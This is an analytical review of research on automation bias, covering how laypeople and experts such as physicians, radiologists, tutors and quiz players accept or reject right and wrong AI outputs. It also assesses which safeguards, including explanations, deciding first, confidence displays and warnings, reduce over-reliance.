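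### Can laypeople spot a poor medical answer?

People who ask a chatbot about their health often have no professional to check its reply. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether laypeople notice poor replies. They took 150 questions from an online health service, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians whether each answer was accurate. By the study's criteria, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

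In one of three experiments, 96 members of the public read a mix of these answers and answers by doctors, without knowing which were which.

| Average rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

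Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers to be valid, and their willingness to follow advice did not differ significantly between the three types of answer. Shekar and colleagues conclude that laypeople trust inaccurate AI answers about as much as they trust doctors.

The result is worrying, but "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. Physicians could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and an answer with three "maybes" and one "yes" was placed in the low-accuracy group. A layperson who accepted such an answer was trusting one that no physician had judged inaccurate. Participants also rated the low-accuracy answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones on every measure in the table, so they may have noticed some difference.

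The doctors' answers are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Participants found them harder to understand, and some were hurried and full of typing errors. People may have favored clear writing, which would be a problem because a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong.

Participants also didn't have to act on the answers. They imagined themselves as the patient and rated what they would do, whereas someone with a real lump or a sick child might look for a second opinion. The study had no group of professionals reading the answers under the same conditions, so it shows that laypeople are poor at detecting weak answers but not how much better a nurse or physiotherapist would be.

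A small additional test with physicians suggests that professionals may judge AI answers more harshly partly because they know an AI wrote them. Three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them significantly lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six others who didn't know saw no significant difference. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the results from the tutors and forecasters. Experts may reject some wrong AI output because they dislike AI output in general.

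GPT-3 is also far behind current models. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the harm from trusting them, but they still make some. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged how four chatbots (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3) answered 222 questions that patients might ask about primary care. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama 3's. Between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe.

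*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes newer models. GPT-5 chose the right level of urgency in 45.5% of 112 answers, hardly more than GPT-4o's 42.0%. Both recognised all 28 emergencies, but they mostly erred by overstating the urgency of other cases. A layperson who followed this advice would rarely stay at home in an emergency but would often seek urgent care unnecessarily. These errors are safer than missing emergencies, though they could still fill emergency departments.

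Such scores also depend on how researchers ask the question, as the title of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) states. Neither test of newer chatbots included lay users, so the results show how often people would encounter a wrong answer but not how often they would believe it.

### When the chatbot doesn't get the full story

Laypeople can get bad advice even if the AI makes no mistake. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for exercises to relieve back pain and doesn't mention that he has recently had trouble controlling his bladder, because he doesn't know that it matters. The exercises may be reasonable for ordinary back pain, but his bladder trouble means he needs urgent medical attention.

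Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the follow-up questions doctors ask in practice before giving advice. Participants read single questions, each with a single answer.

Professional training should help people detect wrong answers and describe cases well. A person needs to know what a right answer looks like to detect a wrong one. Describing a case well also requires knowing which details matter before seeing any answer. Clinicians can often do both. Laypeople who have learned to be suspicious of AI may get better at detecting wrong answers but no better at describing cases.

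According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 open-ended prompts with missing information, to imitate how people try to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert evaluators both considered the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The review gives no comparable figure for complete prompts, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the missing information.

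The two groups of evaluators agreed on only 34% of the answers. If that is a simple percentage, they disagreed on about two thirds, which suggests that non-experts also had trouble judging the answers they received. Both problems can therefore occur in the same conversation.

Researchers can find out whether laypeople describe a case poorly or misuse the chatbot's answers by first giving the chatbot the complete case themselves and then having laypeople describe the same case in their own words. A test of the chatbot alone can't reveal either problem. If the chatbot does well with the complete case but poorly with the laypeople's version, the problem is in the descriptions. If its answers stay good but people still make the wrong decision, the problem is in how they read or use those answers.

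This distinction limits what we can learn about stroke assessment from chatbot studies. In Lee and Chew's experiment, a sensor had measured the movement and the user typed in nothing, so laypeople could not leave out an important detail. Their only possible mistake was failing to notice that the score was wrong. Family members using such a tool at home would have the same difficulty, and they could also unknowingly give the software poor information by placing the camera badly.

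## Why does expertise help, and why does it not help more?

Experts seem to resist wrong AI outputs mainly because they start with better answers and are more confident in them. They also know more about what mistakes look like, but there is little evidence that they are much better overall at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Some of their resistance comes from a general reluctance to follow AI, which makes them reject right outputs too.

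### Better first answers

Experts' initial answers are wrong less often than laypeople's, so experts would finish with fewer wrong answers even if both groups treated advice the same way.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of cases a person gets right alone, *p* the share of AI outputs that are right, *s* the share of right answers the person abandons when the AI is wrong, and *g* the share of errors the person corrects when the AI is right. Then

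accuracy with AI = a·p + a·(1 − p)·(1 − s) + (1 − a)·p·g

The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Berger and colleagues applied it to ten datasets with 1,229 people, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake reviews and other tasks. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time, people abandoned 20% of their right answers when it wrongly disagreed, and they corrected 34% of their errors when it rightly disagreed.

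Suppose an expert who is right in 85% of cases and a layperson who is right in 65% both behave this way. With the AI, the expert scores 85% and the layperson 71%. When the AI is wrong, both give up a fifth of their right answers, but the expert ends up with the AI's answer 32% of the time and the layperson 48%, which makes the expert look much harder to mislead.

In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues found that people's accuracy without AI strongly predicted their accuracy with it. They found no systematic difference between the best and worst performers in how well they told right advice from wrong, or in how readily they accepted it. This suggests that much of experts' advantage with AI comes from better first answers. But they grouped people by their scores within each dataset, not by training, so professionals could still treat advice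 differently from laypeople.

Better first answers can't be the whole explanation. Tutors resisted wrong labels better than untrained people who were equally accurate when working alone.

### Confidence, deserved or not

In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. Each step up the five-point confidence scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right, so people resisted both good and bad advice more when they were confident.

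The same trade-off appears among skilled quiz players. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players competed in nine teams, each with two AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit. Teams gave up right answers for wrong ones in 1.3% of cases when confident and 8.8% when unsure. But when they were wrong and at least one system was right, they failed to switch in 16.9% of cases when confident and 1.1% when unsure.

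Confidence therefore helps people who are usually right when they feel sure. This was mostly true of the players, who had been confident in 95% of their correct first answers and in 18% of the wrong ones where an AI could have helped. Other people judge themselves less well. In an experiment with 249 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

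Professional experience may increase confidence faster than accuracy, especially when professionals don't find out which of their judgments were wrong. A therapist who scores movements for ten years without comparing scores with colleagues could become very sure of an unusual way of scoring. That therapist would be as likely to reject the tool's valid corrections as its errors.

### Knowing what an error looks like

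Knowledge of the task can help people see why the AI's answer is wrong, while confidence only leads them to keep their own. The therapist who noticed that a stroke assessment tool did not account for patients leaning to the side had this knowledge.

*AI, Take the Wheel* offers some evidence that such knowledge helps. A researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted how teams chose between competing answers when they revised their own. Excluding cases where the team adopted an answer both systems gave, teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject ended up right 90.9% of the time. Teams that went by the systems' confidence scores were right 54.5% of the time, but there were only about 11 such cases. Teams probably also find questions easier when they know something about the subject, so better selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

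Even skilled players relied on poor cues when judging explanations, tending to choose ones that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. An explanation that showed an understanding of what the question asked was a better sign that the answer was right. Knowing a subject doesn't necessarily teach people what a language model's mistakes look like.

Many AI errors occur on cases that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and one person working alone was right, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer was right in only 47% of cases. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person was right in 71% of cases. If half of all competent people would make the same mistake as the AI, its wrong answer won't seem odd to many of them.

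### Scepticism, and how to tell it from skill

Experts may also be less inclined to take advice from AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which domain expertise lowered trust in decision support and the likelihood of following it.

General opinions about AI may matter less once people have seen its advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planned events and could ask an AI for help. Those who thought the AI would be useful asked for advice more often but did not rely more on the advice they got.

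The d′ used for the tutoring experiment, also called sensitivity, shows only whether experts are more skilled. To see whether they are more reluctant, we also need the criterion, *c*, which measures how willing a person is to accept any output at all. If *H* is the share of right outputs a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, d′ is z(H) − z(F), as before, and

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative *c* means that the person leans towards accepting, and a positive *c* that they lean towards rejecting.

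In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one. The hypothetical expert accepts 85% of right outputs (H) and 30% of wrong ones (F), while the novice accepts 95% and 60%. The expert's d′ is z(0.85) − z(0.30) = 1.04 − (−0.52) = 1.56. With a tool that is right in a share *p* of cases, the expert's accuracy is p·H + (1 − p)·(1 − F).

| | Expert | Novice |
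|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.26 | −0.95 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 83.5% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time | 79% | 73% |

The novice accepts twice as many wrong outputs as the expert, but is almost as good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Nearly all of the expert's apparent resistance to wrong outputs therefore comes from caution, meaning less willingness to accept any output. If experts kept their ability to tell right from wrong but became as willing to accept outputs as the novice, they would accept about 57% of the wrong ones.

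This caution lowers the expert's accuracy by six percentage points when the AI is right 90% of the time, and raises it by six points when the AI is right 60% of the time. Researchers who counted only the AI errors that people accepted would conclude that the expert had better judgment in both cases.

The tutoring experiment looks much like this example. Tutors and untrained people had nearly the same d′ when they saw only the AI's label, but *c* was about −0.62 for tutors and −0.90 for untrained people.

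### When is caution the right choice?

Whether the expert is too cautious depends on what mistakes cost. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same theory to model people who work with automated classifiers, and treats the best criterion as the one that gives the highest expected payoff. If accepting a wrong output is *k* times as costly as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is

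best c = ln[k · (1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one. The best criterion for our expert is then −1.41, which means accepting about 99% of right outputs and 73% of wrong ones. The expert would be right 91.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 90% they would get by accepting every output. So even a skilled person trying to make as few mistakes as possible would accept most of this tool's errors.

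If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is 0, and the expert should accept only 78% of right outputs and 22% of wrong ones. The expert's actual behaviour in the example would be best if accepting a wrong output were about six times as bad, and the novice's if it were about 2.4 times as bad. So caution that would be excessive in a quiz could be sensible in a clinic where a wrong score leads to the wrong treatment.

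An expert's higher d′ may reflect only better first answers, not better judgment of the AI's outputs. Someone who is right 80% of the time and never looks at the AI will still agree with about 80% of its right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68.

Berger and colleagues avoid this by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. On average, people accepted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. People in these datasets were poor at telling when to change their answers, and they usually kept their first one.

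Small experiments also make d′ unreliable. If someone accepts all of the right outputs, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the share. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs in such cases. Each participant in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment saw only three right outputs per version, which is too few to estimate an individual therapist's sensitivity. With this adjustment, a therapist who accepted all three would get a share of 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5%, instead of 100%. One who accepted two would need no adjustment and would get 67%.

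### Do experts mainly under-rely?

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* states that experts tend to under-rely on AI and novices to over-rely on it. It cites forecasters who discounted an algorithm's advice, and experienced radiologists who were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis when they dismissed the AI.

*AI, Take the Wheel* seems to confirm this for quiz players. Teams failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9% of the cases they initially got wrong, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of those they initially got right. The paper concludes that the players mainly relied on the AI too little. But its detailed results suggest otherwise, though this report reconstructs the counts of mistakes from percentages.

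| | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | Kept a wrong answer when an AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 11 of 666 (1.7%) | 39 of 998 (3.9%) |
| At least one AI gave the team's answer | 3 of 604 (0.5%) | 20 of 31 (64.5%) |
| Neither AI gave the team's answer | 8 of 62 (12.9%) | 19 of 967 (2.0%) |

When teams started with a right answer, at least one AI system nearly always agreed with them, so they had little reason to change it. The 1.7% is low mainly because it includes these cases. When neither system agreed with the team, these experts over-relied on the AI more than they under-relied on it, giving up 12.9% of their right answers and keeping only 2.0% of their wrong ones.

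About half of the under-reliance came from cases where one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. A team that kept its answer in such a case rejected a right output but also accepted a wrong one, so it would be just as reasonable to call this over-reliance.

The figures come from only nine teams and are partly inconsistent. The counts of initially right and initially wrong cases add up to 1,664, but the study recorded only 1,440 of these decisions. According to the paper's text, teams also gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. The detailed results show no such mistakes in the 421 cases where the systems agreed, so the eight mistakes in the last row must have come from cases where both were wrong in different ways.

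The players also knew less than the AIs. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while one of their two AI teammates, picked at random, was right 59.4% of the time. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident, and they adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of those cases. Strong teams tended to under-rely on the AI and weak teams to over-rely on it, but skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using the AI.

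So the claim that experts under-rely is too broad. Professionals may ignore good advice when they feel sure of themselves, as the forecasters seem to have done, but they can rely heavily on AI when a question is outside their knowledge. Non-experts also ignore good advice. Most people in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed were not professionals, and on average people accepted only about a third of the correct outputs that contradicted them.

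### What happens to attention once the AI has answered

People can only use their expertise on evidence they look at. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and use decision aids. It found that people monitor automation too little when several tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affected both naive and expert participants, and simple practice did not overcome it.

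They also found automation bias in both groups, which led people to act on wrong recommendations and to miss problems that the aid had failed to flag. They concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Their review shows that experts are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that they are as vulnerable as beginners. Much of the technology it covers is also older than today's AI. The finding about experts is at least consistent with the radiology results, in which very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong after wrong suggestions.

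Seeing an AI's answer can also remove the doubt that would have made someone look again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. With access to AI advice that was usually wrong, they almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave more wrong answers. They also felt more confident, although advice that contradicts a person's hunch normally lowers their confidence. Higher stakes only partly restored their caution.

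This could matter a lot for experts, because knowing when they are unsure is part of their skill. A therapist who would otherwise have replayed a difficult video may feel that the score has settled the question.

Long, fluent explanations can make this worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

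Checking also takes effort, and it finds errors less often as the tool improves. If a careful check takes one minute and catches any error present, a therapist finds an error every two and a half minutes on average when the tool is wrong in four cases out of ten, but only every ten minutes when it is wrong in one out of ten. Experts may check faster because they know where to look, but a busy expert still has good reason to check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts less often and did worse.

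### Physicians who did not learn that the AI was wrong

Experts could still protect themselves by learning from experience which AI outputs to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians do this when their own patients' outcomes contradict the AI.

The physicians imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with a new drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, half labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

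| | Experiment 1: the drug works (105 physicians) | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Patients given the drug: "high" / "low" sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating of the drug: "high" / "low" sensitivity | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

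In both experiments, physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. They had more than ten years of professional experience on average.

The physicians' decisions made the AI's mistake harder to notice. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" patients, so on average about 19 "high" patients and 14 "low" patients recovered. A physician who looked only at which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right, but the "high" patients did better only because more of them got the drug.

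The physicians also left very few "high" patients untreated, about three out of 30, so they had little chance to learn how many would have recovered anyway. That may explain why they overrated the drug for this group in the first experiment, while their rating for the "low" group was almost exactly right. Alternatively, some physicians may have misread the question. Their ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so they may have forgotten to subtract those who would have recovered without the drug. Neither explanation makes the result much less worrying, because the labels still changed how the physicians treated patients.

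Scepticism didn't seem to protect participants. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues note that the same thing happened to anonymous internet users in an earlier study, and conclude that physicians have the same tendency as other people. But they didn't test laypeople alongside the physicians, and the earlier study hadn't described the labels as coming from an AI, so laypeople might have learned somewhat better or worse in the same experiment. The experiment also had no group without labels or with labels from a human, so we can't tell how much the AI itself mattered.

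The physicians also couldn't use their main advantage, medical knowledge, because the disease was fictitious. With a real disease, they might have noticed that the labels made no medical sense. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about a disease, and that physicians train to follow established protocols. The experiment tested whether medical training makes people good at checking a tool against outcomes, and on this task the training wasn't enough.

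The quiz players learned much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that when the two systems disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The players saw both systems' answers whichever one they followed, so they missed less of the evidence because of their choices.

Therapists may be in a position more like the physicians'. Suppose a tool predicts which stroke patients will benefit from intensive therapy, and a clinic gives those patients more of it. If the therapy works, those patients will recover better than the others even if the tool picked them at random, and its predictions will look correct to the therapists.

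## Which safeguards work, and for which users?

Researchers have not found a safeguard that reliably stops people from accepting wrong outputs while leaving them willing to accept right ones. The most promising results come from warnings about specific cases and from explanations that people can check against something they know. Training in AI has not been enough to stop physicians from accepting wrong outputs, and explanations sometimes make those outputs more convincing.

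It is harder to say which safeguards suit which users, because most experiments tested only professionals or only laypeople. The one experiment that found opposite effects for more and less expert users grouped them by how expert they considered themselves.

### When is an explanation worth checking?

An explanation is supposed to show people why the AI gave an output, so that they can reject the output if the reasons are bad. This works only if they read the explanation critically. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) treats that as a choice, in which people weigh the effort and reward of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI.

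In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much they overrelied on it. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions.

A simplified version of this reasoning shows when checking pays. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error, *B* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *C* the cost of a check. A person who weighs only these things will check if

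*q* · *d* · *B* > *C*

Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of five, checking catches three out of four errors, and a missed error adds ten minutes of work later. Each check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × 10, or 1.5 minutes. If checking takes two minutes, it takes longer than it saves, but an explanation that cuts the time to one minute makes it worthwhile. If the tool improves to one error in 20 cases, a check saves only about 23 seconds, so it isn't worthwhile even with the explanation.

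Experts can probably check an AI's advice faster than laypeople can, so the same explanation could help a therapist and be useless to a layperson. The maze studies can't test this because maze solving has no domain experts to compare with laypeople.

### Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. One group worked without AI. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and a fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

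| What radiologists saw | Share of AI diagnoses that were right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 |

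The results are ranges because the explanation was sometimes right when the diagnosis was wrong, and vice versa. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the reasoning group's advantage probably came from the AI, which was right about one more patient in 20 when its output included the reasoning. That patient could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points between these two groups.

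Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that accounted for whether the outputs were right (p = 0.016), but it had no significant benefit on patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The list misled radiologists most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The comparison is rough because the first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven patients, while the diagnosis given with reasoning was wrong for only four. It also counts radiologists as following the AI even if they would have made the same mistake alone. The overall pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in radiology, and for generalists and specialists.

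Sometimes an explanation reveals the AI's error but still doesn't help the user. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models.

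*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they had an ordinary model with explanations, but fell seriously when they had a biased one. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but seeing these explanations did not help clinicians restore their accuracy. To benefit, they had to realise both that the model had used the highlighted area and that the area had no bearing on the diagnosis. Knowing a lot about lungs is enough to judge whether the area is relevant, but not to recognise that the model used it.

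Later research also gives little support to highlighting. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The increase from adding highlighting was not significant. These are averages over all scans, so highlighting could still have had an effect on the scans where the AI was wrong.

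Written reasons may even reduce professionals' resistance to wrong AI advice. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, adding written reasons to a wrong label raised tutors' error rate by nine percentage points and untrained participants' by four. This halved the gap between the two groups' error rates, though the narrowing could be due to chance.

### Does the best format depend on the task?

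Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments, starting with the visual puzzle experiment in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. In the second, 100 new participants each worked on ten similar puzzles. In the third, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. In both of these later experiments, the AI was right in six cases out of ten, and different groups saw different kinds of support.

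| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: right answers followed / wrong answers corrected | Logic questions: right answers followed / wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% / 16.2% | 89.2% / 47.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 75.8% / 37.5% | 55.0% / 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw AI-written explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who saw explanations written by human experts and 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They were also the only group to do better than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time.

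On the visual puzzles, the explanations seem to have had the opposite effect, as people corrected errors least often when given them. But the differences between kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and accuracy was nearly the same for all of them.

A likely reason is that people can compare a verbal argument with the wording of a logic question. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to translate words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. This fits Vasconcelos's account, in which explanations help when they make checking easy.

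The two experiments also differed in which AI wrote the explanations. ChatGPT-5 wrote them for the logic questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them for the puzzles, so the better explanations may have come from the better model. In the puzzle experiment, the probabilities also came from a different AI than the explanations, and people may have found one system's errors easier to spot. The paper gives exactly the same test result for corrected errors and for accuracy on the logic questions, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The gain in accuracy is still large enough to be convincing.

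A tool can show users the material behind its output instead of explaining the output. Warren and colleagues asked 208 laypeople to check factual claims with an AI verdict and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed.

Participants used 36% of wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when an explanation defended the verdict, and 32% when it described why the AI was uncertain. For right verdicts, the figures were 73%, 76% and 71%. The differences between explanation conditions were not significant. Warren and colleagues think the evidence made up for the missing explanations. This is plausible but untested, because every participant had access to the evidence.

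The explanations did lead people to check less evidence. The figure was 83% without an explanation and 55% to 57% with one. The paper describes this figure both as the share of evidence documents people opened and as the share of cases in which they opened all of them. Relying on an explanation instead of the documents can save time, but users may miss evidence that would have exposed a mistake. A therapist who reads a chart instead of replaying the video faces the same risk.

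### Does it help to decide first?

Asking people for their own answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these functions reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was also largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". People who don't enjoy it may benefit less from the safeguard even though they may need it more.

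A later trial with physicians casts some doubt on the value of deciding before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. The system then compared the two analyses and commented on where they differed.

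Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who decided first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher than those who decided first, by 8.9 points.

Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so their study leaves open whether deciding first protects against its errors. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with the physicians' 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people keep their own answers is likely to lower their scores, even if it saves them from some mistakes. A study cited by Spitzer and colleagues is consistent with this, since suggestions helped physicians more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

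The trial also revealed two practical problems with deciding first. One is that physicians had to enter their own analysis into the chatbot, which then tended to repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first can't correct it, and may make a wrong diagnosis look confirmed. Software that scores a movement from sensor data doesn't have this problem, as long as it never receives the therapist's score.

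The other problem is that some people skip the step of deciding first. Six of the 43 physicians asked to do it did not always follow the instructions, and some pasted in the case without their own answer. Among those who did follow them, deciding first took about a minute and a half longer per case. Physicians in a busy clinic would have more reason to skip it than volunteers in a trial.

Everett and colleagues included 39 residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 fully qualified physicians. Years of experience had no significant effect on scores, but we can't tell from that whether the order mattered more for one group than for the other.

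Therapists and laypeople in Lee and Chew's stroke rehabilitation experiment also made their own decisions before seeing the AI's output. Wrong outputs still led both groups to change some right answers to wrong ones, even with counterfactual explanations.

### Showing how sure the tool is

If a tool displays its confidence, people can concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if people respond to the displayed confidence and it is lower when the tool is wrong.

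People respond to an AI's displayed certainty even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. Warren and colleagues' participants used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. Displaying confidence could therefore increase overreliance on an overconfident tool.

Showing probabilities barely changed accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment, even though people seem to have paid attention to them. People who saw the probabilities corrected somewhat more wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer (35.0% against 27.5%), but followed fewer right ones (55.0% against 62.5%). By contrast, the distance-based display for stroke assessment made people reject fewer right outputs but hardly reduced their acceptance of wrong ones.

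A warning that comes from outside the tool may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged judgments by three language models from different families.

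Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest evidence that a safeguard can help professionals when some outputs are wrong, but it comes from one trial, and the true effect could be quite small. The published summary combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the lights also discouraged physicians from following good advice. It also doesn't distinguish the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

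The lights may work less well on real errors. Other language models can probably detect a mistake that researchers inserted into an otherwise good answer more easily than one that several models would make themselves. All three could approve an answer with such a shared error, and the light would be green. A stroke assessment tool would also need two or three independent models of patients' movements, and models trained on the same therapist's scores would tend to share that therapist's errors.

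### Withholding doubtful outputs

A tool can also withhold an output that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. This keeps users from accepting the wrong outputs it withholds, but it may also change how they treat the rest.

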